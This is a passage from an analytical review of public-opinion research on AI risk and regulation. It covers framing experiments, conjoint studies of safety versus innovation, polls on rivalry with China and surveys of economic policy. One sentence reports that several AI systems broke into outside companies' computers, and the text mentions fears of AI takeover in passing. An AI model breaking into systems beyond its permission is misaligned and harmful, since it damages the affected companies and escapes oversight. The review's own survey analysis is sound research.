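Rating scales also make distraction hard to detect, because a person can give every danger a high score, while parliaments and newspapers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against distraction within individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds no sign of a decline in those areas either, and reports that attention to immediate concerns has in some cases grown alongside talk of existential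 risk. That is reassuring, although attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without such talk. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, which is more cautious than the article's title.

Study 2 also measured support for AI governance, and the series included a petition for responsible AI development, but the article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. It therefore shows that headlines can change beliefs about AI, but not whether they change support for any law.

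### Fear, hope and whether a measure would work

Johanna Roniger compared beliefs with policy support in an experiment for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles said that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or people lost control of it. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

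The fear article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers found it less credible than the other articles, which may have limited its effect.

Roniger then asked about a federal agency to regulate AI, using Elsey and Moss's comparison with the regulation of medicines. All three articles increased support, the hope article most, but the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The fear article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to favour the pause.

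This pattern makes sense if people consider both how large a danger is and whether a measure would reduce it:

expected benefit of a measure = size of the danger × share of the danger it removes

Suppose Gita thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and that regulation would halve it, a reduction of 5 percentage points. If a frightening article raises her estimate of the danger to 14% without changing her opinion of regulation, the expected reduction rises to 7 points. If she instead reads a hopeful article that raises her estimate only to 11% but persuades her that regulation would cut the risk by 70%, the expected reduction rises to 7.7 points. The hopeful article gives her more reason to want regulation, even though it leaves her less afraid than the frightening one would.

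A pause is different because most people can easily imagine how stopping dangerous work would prevent harm, so fear may be enough to make them support one. Someone who has just read that safety research is going well has less reason to stop everything. It would therefore be consistent to support regulation after reading the hopeful article and a pause after reading the frightening one.

Roniger's analysis supports this account, since people who thought regulation would work were more likely to want it. Beliefs about remedies mattered in the radon interviews too, where homeowners who thought contamination was permanent saw little point in testing. Such beliefs may also explain why, as Roniger notes, Republicans already saw more risk from AI but supported regulating it less.

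But she randomly assigned only the articles, not readers' feelings or their beliefs about regulation. Someone who already wanted an agency might call regulation effective for that reason. She also used only one article per emotion, and acknowledges that the articles differed in other ways. The hope article described efforts to reduce the danger, so its readers may have responded more to new information about solutions than to a hopeful tone.

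Raising concern about AI is fairly easy. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI, and every story increased concern. Roniger's results suggest that a campaigner can't predict from concern alone which measure people will support.

### Choosing the most compelling message

Campaigners have also tested which dangers are most likely to make people act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times.

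Messages about jobs did best overall, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the paper's breakdown by age, it ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Making people choose between messages stops them from rating everything highly. But the scores are relative, so they can't show how persuasive any message is. If a message about jobs would persuade 25% of readers to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 20%, the jobs message would rank higher, even though both worked. The ranking would be the same if they would persuade only 2% and 1%. The test also included no questions about which laws people wanted.

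Each theme had only three messages, so one poorly scoring message can also lower the whole theme's average. In the mental health theme, a message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real" did badly. Without it, the theme would have scored about as well as the average theme.

The paper's stated purpose is to find out how to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which also surveys the public to find the groups most likely to take action. Trippenbach and colleagues think that worries about jobs and children could lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that a campaign based on these worries might achieve only minor changes, such as age limits on chatbots.

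For many parents, though, an age limit may be the right remedy. Someone who fears that a chatbot will harm their teenager has a coherent reason to support one, and less reason to care about audits of the most powerful models. Campaigners face a different difficulty with jobs. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people found the threat to jobs the most compelling danger but rarely connected it with political action, often because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

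### Electricity, regulation and subsidies

Beliefs and policy views are easier to compare when an experiment measures both on the same scale. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 Americans in 2025 in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. One group read that AI could reduce the energy used in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Another read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read neither text.

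On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment slightly positive, at 8.5. The text about savings raised this rating by 20.5 points, and the text about electricity use lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies started at 41.7. It fell by 4.2 points among people who read about savings and rose by 5.4 among those who read about electricity use. Support for regulation therefore changed only about a fifth as much as beliefs about AI's environmental effect.

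Even these small shifts are uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for a change only in the predicted direction. The 4.2-point fall was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.069). The 5.4-point rise was significant (p = 0.027), but an ordinary two-sided test would double its p-value to 0.054, just above the threshold.

People may have seen the connection even though policy support changed less. Zaller and Feldman's account predicts something like this. Suppose someone decides whether to support regulating AI companies by averaging five equally important considerations, including electricity. If the electricity consideration moves by 29 points, the average moves by about 6, close to the 5.4 in the experiment. The number five is invented, but people who want AI companies regulated usually have more than one reason.

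Support for government subsidies changed much more. The text about savings in buildings increased support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling by 15.4 points, three-quarters of its effect on the belief. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger because the text and the policy were both about energy in buildings. That would fit Roniger's finding that people respond to evidence that a measure works.

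Many respondents may instead have answered from the paragraph they had just read, since few people can already have had an opinion about subsidies for AI-run heating. Their support would then be closer to a non-attitude than to a reasoned preference. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help show which explanation is right.

People who read any of the texts also felt four or five points less informed about AI and the environment than those who read nothing, which suggests that people had thought little about the subject. It made almost no difference whether a text cited a scientist or a news report.

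### Using AI instead of reading about it

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024) gave people direct experience of AI. In July 2023, the researchers set 1,041 working-age Britons three tasks: improving a badly written email, judging two opposing texts about a universal basic income, and answering questions on a difficult passage. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to.

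The researchers expected that using ChatGPT would make people fear for their jobs and therefore want more government support. In the control group, 19% thought a machine was likely to replace them within five years, and using ChatGPT made no clear difference to this. But it raised support for government-provided training by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Support for guaranteed jobs and for unemployment benefits rose by 0.14 and 0.13 points, but these increases could be due to chance.

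Haslberger and colleagues think that using ChatGPT made people worry about others who might lose out. They didn't predict this, and the written answers at the end of the survey don't fit it well. ChatGPT users wrote slightly less about job losses and government help, and slightly more about what AI can't do.

In the basic income task, people in the ChatGPT group may have asked the chatbot to weigh up arguments about welfare shortly before answering questions about welfare. If its answers favoured government support, they could also have influenced users' opinions directly. An experiment with tasks unrelated to social policy could check this.

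The answers about AI itself moved in the other direction. Using ChatGPT reduced the share who considered AI a serious threat to humanity from 49% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to limit some forms of it from 67% to 58%. In this case, policy support changed almost as much as the belief. A single question about "government action on AI" would have hidden two opposite changes, because a person can consistently want fewer limits on AI and more training for workers.

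Earlier experiments on automation, which Haslberger and colleagues summarise, also show that the results depend on what is measured. Baobao Zhang found in 2022 that information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk without changing their policy preferences. In the same year, Gallego and colleagues found that a similar warning increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

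### A machine that acts and a machine that feels

Films often show machines that both have feelings and act on their own. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated these two traits in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. The autonomous Corion could switch itself on and stopped its calculations to read about wind. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came in. Other participants read that Corion lacked one or both traits.

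The researchers then measured how harmful people thought AI in general was, and whether they supported bans on advanced AI.

| Experiment | What Corion had | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomy | Rose | No clear change |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentience | Rose | Rose |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomy | Rose | No clear change |
| 3 (741 people) | Sentience | No clear change | Fell |
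| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomy | Rose | No clear change |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Sentience | No clear change | No clear change |

Autonomy increased perceived harm every time, while sentience did so only once. But in Experiment 2, people rated the sentient Corion about 37 points more autonomous on a 100-point scale, although the description covered only its senses and feelings. This helps explain why people in the FrameWorks interviews became less afraid of an AI takeover after reading that AI isn't conscious. If people assume that a machine with feelings will act on its own, telling them that it has no feelings may also reassure them about what it will do.

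The experiments found no clear effect on support for bans, but they were too small to rule out that perceived harm affects policy views. In Experiment 1, the autonomous Corion increased perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.51. Even if the whole correlation were due to fear causing support, support would rise by only 0.28 × 0.51 = 0.14 standard deviations. The actual rise was 0.12, close to this prediction, but with 254 people the margin of error was about 0.25.

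The same calculation for Experiment 4 predicts a rise of about 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.10. Even if perceived harm influences support for bans about as much as the surveys suggest, these experiments would probably have missed it. They do show that one story about a fictional assistant has little effect on what people want banned.

The measures may also have been a poor match for the danger. One question was about banning AI-enhanced humans and another about banning sentient AI. None was about requiring a reliable off switch, which someone unsettled by an assistant that switches itself on might prefer.

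The results for sentience are harder to explain. Support for bans rose with sentience in Experiment 2 (p = 0.016) but fell with it in Experiment 3 (p = 0.037). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's release before Experiment 3 may have changed how people reacted, or that labelling autonomy and sentience separately may have confused them. In Experiment 4 they removed the labels and roughly doubled the number of participants, and sentience had no clear effect on support for bans. Both earlier results could therefore have been chance.

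### How far beliefs and policy support move

This table compares the experiments that report both kinds of change.

| Experiment | What people read or did | Change in belief | Change in policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Read about AI's electricity use | AI is good for the environment: −29 points on a 200-point scale | Environmental regulation: +5 points |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Read about energy savings in buildings | The same: +21 points | Environmental regulation: −4 points; subsidies: +15 points |
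| Haslberger and colleagues | Used ChatGPT | AI is a serious threat: −10 percentage points | Limits on AI: −8 percentage points |
| Pauketat and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Read about an autonomous AI | AI is harmful: +0.28 standard deviations | Bans: +0.12 standard deviations |
| Pauketat and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Read about a sentient AI | The same: +0.32 standard deviations | Bans: +0.30 standard deviations |

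Policy support moved less than beliefs in every row, though the gap ranges from large to almost nothing. Part of the gap may come from the belief questions, because someone who has just read that AI uses as much electricity as a country can answer a question about AI and the environment by repeating the text. To answer the question about regulation, they also have to decide whether a law would help and whether it would be worth having. The 29-point change therefore probably overstates how much people changed their minds.

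The changes in policy support are also small compared with the 42-point gap between two AI Policy Institute questions that offered different alternatives to a temporary ban. A politician trying to predict how voters will react to a bill may learn more from the alternatives offered in a poll than from frightening news about AI.

### One text, one side and one sitting

These experiments mostly measured people's views soon after they had read a text or used ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the changes lasted. Brodeur and colleagues list how long the effects last as a question for future research. Until someone answers it, the 15-point increase in support for subsidies shouldn't count as a stable preference.

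Prior exposure could make the effects look too small. By the time of Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, AI scientists and company leaders had signed a widely reported statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the control group must have heard such warnings, so the experiment measured the effect of reading five more headlines rather than of hearing the idea for the first time. Haslberger and colleagues recruited only people who already had a ChatGPT account, when about one in six of the Britons the pollster screened had one. People new to ChatGPT might have been more impressed or more alarmed.

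In most of these experiments, people also read only one side. Readers of the electricity text weren't told that AI might save energy, which an opponent of regulation would point out in a real campaign. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparing AI with nuclear war or pandemics might provoke a backlash, although its data don't clearly show one. It adds that people who reject the comparison might still support action on AI risk. An experiment that measured only agreement with the warning would miss their support.

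The experiments also predate the autumn of 2026, when data centres were an election issue and AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown. Someone who has heard for months about a data centre planned for their county probably already has an opinion on AI and electricity, so a paragraph about Ireland's consumption would probably move them less than it moved readers in 2025. The effect of extinction headlines is harder to predict. Readers may find them more credible now that people who build AI want to slow down, or may have heard the warning too often for five more headlines to matter.

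## Choices with costs: rivalry with China, slower innovation and competing goals

A frightening article can raise support for a pause on AI, but a legislator can't tell from this what people would give up to get one. Safety rules could delay a useful medicine, slow economic growth or help a rival country catch up. Most polls don't mention these drawbacks, so they can't show whether support responds to them reasonably. Some researchers therefore make people choose between two things they want, and others present an opponent's argument and measure how much support remains.

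### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people compare two proposals whose features vary at random and choose the one they prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features, and each feature had two possible values. A respondent might have seen this pair:

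| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Everyone compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

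Someone who chose Proposal 1 might have wanted safety, government rules or national rules, and a single choice can't show which. Randomly varying the proposals' features over many choices solves this problem. Safety and innovation proposals each came from governments half the time and from technology firms half the time, so if safety proposals won more often, the reason must have been their objective.

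The usual measure is the marginal mean, the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose. A feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%, because every pair has one winner and one loser. In this experiment, people chose safety proposals 56.3% of the time and innovation proposals 43.8%, a gap of about 12 points. Government authorities beat technology firms by only about three points, and international rules beat national ones by about the same.

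The format also prevents people from agreeing with everything, since they can't choose both proposals. In a separate question, respondents rated each proposal from 1 to 7, so they could support both. Safety proposals averaged about 4.7 and innovation proposals about 4.5, where 4 is neutral. People mildly supported both goals, so either one would probably have looked popular in a poll that asked about it alone.

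### From 56% of proposals to 61% of contests

The 56% understates how often respondents chose a safety proposal over an innovation proposal when shown one of each. In many pairs, both proposals had the same objective. A respondent who saw two safety proposals had to choose one and reject the other, whatever they thought of safety, so these pairs pull the marginal mean towards 50%.

Three features with two values each make eight possible proposals, and Lundgren and Tallberg never paired a proposal with an identical one. Each proposal therefore had seven possible opponents, three of which shared its objective. Three in seven is 43%. If *p* is the share of direct contests that safety won, then:

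0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *p* = 56.3%

This gives a *p* of about 61%, well below the 80% or more of people who tell pollsters that AI needs safety measures.

Part of the difference comes from random answers. About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed a demanding attention check. Jenke and King found a 23% switching rate, which would result if everyone picked the option they like less 13% of the time. At that error rate, a true split of 65 to 35 in favour of safety would look like 61 to 39. The proposal listed first won 56% of the time, but this didn't favour either objective because each appeared first equally often.

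The 61% figure also isn't the share of people who prefer safety, because safety can win that often even if most people prefer innovation when everything else is equal. Suppose that 40% of respondents always choose safety, while the other 60% prefer innovation but care more about who makes the rules and where they apply. In a quarter of direct contests, the two proposals are alike on those other features, and the 60% choose innovation. In the rest, they decide on the other features, and if they disagree with each other about those, they choose safety half the time, or in 37.5% of all direct contests. Safety would then win 40 + 60 × 0.375 = 62.5% of contests.

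Answers to a direct question suggest that this didn't happen in the United States. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked for their top priority on AI. Safety got 76% and innovation 12%, so safety had 86% of those who chose one of the two. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents chose safety in about 65% of direct comparisons.

Innovation was the alternative to safety in both surveys, so the difference between 86% in the poll and 65% in the conjoint experiment doesn't show that people abandon safety once they see what they would give up for it. Correcting for random answers would raise the 65% to about 70%, and some people in the experiment will have based their choice on another feature. The poll also took place nine months later, after several AI systems had broken into outside companies' computers, which may have made safety more popular.

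### Seven countries

The safety gap ranged from 22 points in the United Kingdom to one point in China. A positive number in the table means people preferred the first option in the column heading. The third column converts the safety gap in the same way as before.

| Country | Safety over innovation, points | Direct contests won by safety | Government over technology firms, points | International over national rules, points |
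|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22 | 69% | +5 | +3 |
| Germany | +21 | 68% | +6 | +4 |
| United States | +17 | 65% | +3 | 0 |
| South Africa | +14 | 62% | −3 | +7 |
| Brazil | +9 | 58% | −3 | +5 |
| India | +3 | 53% | +2 | +5 |
| China | +1 | 51% | +10 | −4 |

The measured preference for safety in India and China could be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there care more about economic growth, which is plausible, but seven countries are too few to test the idea. The results for India, South Africa and the United Kingdom are also less certain, because few people with little education took part there and the researchers counted some respondents 16 or 17 times to compensate. Without any weighting, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both India and China.

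People's choices also depended on what the AI was for. The preference for international rules was about five points for AI in warfare and two for AI in the workplace and policing. This makes sense, because one country can regulate its own call centres but can't stop an arms race alone. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between governments and firms.

Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to favour government rules more, but found only a modest difference. They measured left-right ideology with three questions about equal incomes, public ownership and whether governments should provide for everyone. Social position mattered more. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these.

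Seeing AI as a risk had a correlation of only 0.11 with agreeing that AI requires regulation, because people who see AI mainly as an opportunity also want it regulated. But when people had to choose between safety and innovation, those who saw more risk were clearly more likely to choose safety. The forced choice therefore showed a link between perceived risk and policy preference that was barely visible in answers to the general question.

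Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy, which favours innovation and self-regulation, doesn't match what Americans want. The 17-point gap on safety reasonably supports this. The support is much weaker on who should make the rules, where the gap is three points, and on international rules, where there is no gap. The proposals also didn't state how much innovation people would lose by choosing safety, so some respondents may have assumed they would lose very little.

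### An arms race, before and after ChatGPT

American politicians usually describe the cost of regulating AI in terms of rivalry with China. In September 2026, when AI company leaders were calling for a slower pace, President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI, wins". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him alongside five polls in which 55% to 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. If Trump is right, those people might regret a slowdown.

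The first experiment on this argument dates from 2018. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey, told all respondents that an AI arms race was beginning between the two countries. One group read nothing more. Each of the other three read a short news article:

- A senior US security official wanted heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
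- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking appeared in an article with the same warning, and wanted AI to serve all of humanity.

On average, respondents weakly agreed both that the US should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so knowing someone's view on cooperation would barely help predict their view on investment.

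Supporting both policies isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a government can build weapons while it negotiates limits on them, as both superpowers did in the Cold War. If some respondents tended to agree with every statement, that could also have hidden some real opposition between the two policies.

Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The article quoting Hawking contained the same warning about war but had very little effect. If people had been weighing the risk of war, both articles should have reduced their support. Either the result is partly due to chance or the speaker mattered.

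An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found a larger shift. At first, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After being asked to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible, so the lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17.

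In the same poll, 43% thought that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, but only 33% wanted the fastest possible development. So at least 10% of the sample thought Chinese leadership was the greater risk and still didn't want development to go as fast as possible. They may have doubted that limits would give China the lead.

### Why recent China polls seem to disagree

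More recent headlines conflict. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) says that Americans agree with the White House that the country must win the AI race. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters prefer stricter rules. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) falls between the two.

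| Survey | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025; 2,000 US adults | Importance of US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026; 3,488 US adults | Importance of US leadership in AI, in words | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| America's New Majority Project, undated | Limits or the fastest possible development, after considering the threat from China | 50% limits, 33% fastest |
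| Swartz, April 2026; 2,702 registered US voters | Stricter rules, even if that could give China the lead | A majority for stricter rules |

RAND's and Pew's results largely agree, though their headline figures differ. In RAND's survey, 44.5% of respondents rated US leadership 9 or 10, close to the 43% in Pew's who called it extremely or very important. RAND's 72% includes ratings as low as 6, just above the middle of the scale. Pew's figure rises to 77% with "somewhat important" answers included. It is fair to say that about four in ten Americans, rather than seven in ten, consider US leadership crucial.

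Neither survey asked people to give anything up, so someone could say that American leadership and careful management of AI are both important, rating leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9, for example. In an earlier survey that Swartz's firm, Change Research, ran in March 2025, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. A majority also wanted stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. Swartz reasonably concludes that voters want both leadership and safety, and that most choose safety when they can't have both.

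The New Majority poll and Swartz's survey present competition with China differently. The New Majority poll asked people to think about China as a threat and then offered the fastest possible development as the alternative to limits. Swartz's question mentioned losing the lead only as a possibility, so a voter who thinks it unlikely can choose stricter rules without feeling that they have given anything up. More respondents chose limits in both polls, though, and the polls were probably taken far enough apart for opinion to have changed too.

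People also disagree about whether the United States has a lead to lose. In Pew's survey, 12% thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. When asked about giving up America's lead, some of the 36% may choose stricter rules because they think the lead is already gone, while others may want to speed up to catch up with China.

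The parties differ more on leadership than on safety. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety first. Swartz also found that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more Republicans wanted it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China.

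*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey in which more respondents supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than agreed that America should lead China in technology. Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals, so the results don't show which one they would sacrifice for the other. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes musicians, actors and writers whose jobs AI threatens, sponsored the survey.

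### When the China argument should change someone's mind

The argument is relevant to only some fears about AI. Gita, from the earlier example, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks regulation would halve it. Suppose she hears that half of that risk comes from Chinese developers, whom an American law wouldn't bind. The law would then remove 2.5 percentage points of risk instead of 5. It would remove even less if American restraint encouraged Chinese developers to take more risks.

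So Gita has a good reason to become less keen on an American law, and a reason to want an agreement that binds both countries, which would remove the full 5 points if China complied. Even if she thought there was only a one in four chance that China would comply, the expected reduction would be 2.5 + 0.25 × 2.5, or about 3.1 points, as long as the United States did.

In message tests in August 2026, Engagious (2026) found that some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States regulated its own industry. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their view passes the match test, because such an agreement would close a real gap in a national law. Distrust of China is the obvious difficulty, since 74% of Americans in the New Majority poll didn't trust its Communist Party to keep such an agreement.

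Elif, who fears fraud by cloned voices, should react differently. She wants banks to confirm large payments by a second route, which would protect her whoever has the best AI. If hearing about China made her drop the idea, she would be responding to the argument's tone rather than its content. A pollster could check for this by asking people which danger worries them most, then presenting the China argument to a random half of them. If people's preferences are coherent, support should fall more for limits on powerful models than for rules against fraud.

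Most Americans support working towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, even after considering detailed arguments against it. In summer 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 American adults. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes and included briefings and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both sides had reviewed. In the end, 74% favoured working towards the treaty, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) hardly differed.

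This seems to conflict with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Americans have no preference for international rules, even in warfare, but the alternatives in each study explain much of the difference. Rejecting the treaty would have left no international ban, while rejecting an international proposal in the conjoint experiment still left national regulation.

### Seventy-nine economic policies and a counterargument

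The largest survey to show people arguments on both sides concerns jobs and money. For *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), CSAIP, a US group that develops economic policies for AI, worked with Blue Rose Research to test 79 ideas, including wage insurance, new taxes on AI and a national investment fund. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. CSAIP reports net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against.

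After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents. The top 12 led by about 40 points or more, equivalent to at least 70% against 30%. In all, 48 led by at least 15 points, and the other 13 led by less. A 15-point lead would disappear if only 7.5% of respondents changed sides.

Retraining and other policies for workers kept the most support. Policies on taxes, income support and company ownership kept less support as groups, though taxing the wealthy to pay for training or care work was popular. According to CSAIP, the tax and ownership policies use the least familiar mechanisms.

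Of the 18 policies that lost, 17 directly mentioned AI. CSAIP says that 48 of the policies did so and that 31 of those had majority support, which implies that 30 of the other 31 policies had it too. Those others were ordinary economic proposals that CSAIP included for comparison. Most people already have an opinion on something like public health insurance, and one opposing sentence is unlikely to change it, but few have an opinion on "data dividends". One would expect this pattern if some of the support for new AI policies came from non-attitudes, but the new ideas may also be worse.

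CSAIP calls the opposing arguments "strong" when it presents this result, but elsewhere describes them as very short and as "basic opposition". The Maryland survey's arguments were a much tougher test. A real campaign would also repeat its best attack many times, so a policy that keeps its support after a one-sentence argument could still fail.

The popular policies also tend to put the cost on people other than the respondents. CSAIP found particular support for taking money from corporations and the wealthiest Americans, and for making AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. Supporting these policies is coherent, and for job losses, they would make the people who profit pay for the remedy. But this support doesn't show whether respondents would pay anything themselves. Asking them about a $200 yearly tax on every household to fund retraining would be a better test.

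Poll results on a public stake in AI companies can look different when respondents aren't told of any drawbacks. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies* (2026) reports that 69% of 1,690 adults in a July poll by Verasight supported forcing AI companies to hand half of their stock to a public fund. The article itself lists objections about property rights and reduced investment. CSAIP's weaker results for ownership policies suggest that such objections could reduce support, though the two surveys may have described the fund differently.

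### Priorities, delays and lost benefits

A government has limited time and attention, so it can't do everything at once. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 adults in June which measures from a list they would want policymakers to adopt, and let them choose more than one. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres, paid out to all Americans, which 39.9% chose. Free retraining was chosen by 37.3%, easier unemployment benefits by 36.3%, and a ban on AI by 17.7%.

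People who skip an item on a list may still support it, so the 37.3% for retraining doesn't contradict the strong support that CSAIP found. The 37.3% is a better guide to what people would ask for without being prompted by a yes-or-no question. *AI Governance*, a survey by Fathom, a US organisation that works on AI policy, found a similar pattern for equal access to AI. Americans broadly agreed that everyone should share the benefits, but statements to that effect came at the bottom of every ranking.

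People are more divided about delaying a product when the faster option also offers some protection. On child safety, Fathom's respondents were split between requiring checks before launch and allowing a faster launch with continued monitoring. The AI Policy Institute had found 71% in favour of mandatory tests before release when the alternative was simply to oppose them. Someone who cares about children's safety but thinks problems show up only once children use the product could support tests in the institute's question and choose monitoring in Fathom's.

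The same thing happens with data centres. Navigator Research gave people an argument for building more of them to create jobs and compete with countries like China, then tested two replies. The reply that accepted more building but promised to protect consumers and the environment did 40 points better than the one that aimed only to slow or stop construction. Many people apparently want the benefits of data centres but object to paying for them through their electricity bills.

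General questions about lost benefits reveal people's broad attitudes but little about which benefits they would give up for which protections. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, but only 35.6% agreed that those benefits would make it irresponsible not to create it. A person can reject both statements by thinking that society may develop AI but has no duty to.

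Mentioning a drawback doesn't necessarily reduce support. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent standards in response to a question that mentioned slower development. But the question didn't specify how much slower. Someone who pictures a three-month delay and someone who pictures a ten-year delay can both say yes, so the result doesn't show how many would accept either.

A conjoint experiment could answer this by making the delay one of the features. Suppose adding independent safety tests raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points, and each year of delay to new medicines lowered it by 10. Respondents would then, on average, accept about 18 months of delay in exchange for the tests. If a ten-year delay reduced support no more than a six-month delay, most people would be ignoring the length of the delay, and their support would fail the test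 of coherence. Lundgren and Tallberg had a good reason to use only three simple features, which was to help people follow the comparison, but their results can't show how much delay or expense people would accept.

### When falling support is a good sign

Campaigners on both sides tend to treat a drop in support as proof that the support was shallow, and sometimes they are right. In 2018, the same warning about war had a clear effect when it came with a quotation from Musk but not when it came with one from Hawking. That difference is hard to explain as a considered view of military spending.

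The 16-point fall in the New Majority poll is different, because the argument raised a possible consequence of limits, one that many people care about. Someone who had thought only about dangerous American AI learned, or remembered, that other countries build it too. If they believed limits would let China take the lead, it would be odd if their support didn't change. The 50% who still wanted limits may also have weighed the argument and found it unconvincing, or decided that safety mattered more.

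The poll can't show how many people were weighing one goal against another. The question about China included no counterargument, such as that the United States might limit AI and still keep its lead, or that both countries could agree to slow down. It also came just before people gave their second answer, so the threat was fresh in their minds. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the same shift could come from people who had no settled view and answered based on the last thing they read.

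A better experiment would vary the stated chance that limits on AI would make America lose its lead. One group might read that experts put this chance at 10%, another that they put it at 60%, and a third might read the 60% figure followed by the case for an international agreement. If people are weighing this risk, support for limits should be lower in the second group than in the first, and higher in the third than in the second.

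## Repeated surveys and deliberation: whether preferences last

Pollsters who mention China and then ask about limits on AI learn what people think at that moment, but not whether the preference lasts. Several organisations now repeat their questions about AI, but most publish only totals, which can stay steady even if many people change their answers.

Suppose a pollster asks the same 300 people in March and September whether companies should need a licence to develop powerful AI:

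| | Yes in September | No in September | Total in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in March | 130 | 50 | 180 |
| No in March | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Total in September | 180 | 120 | 300 |

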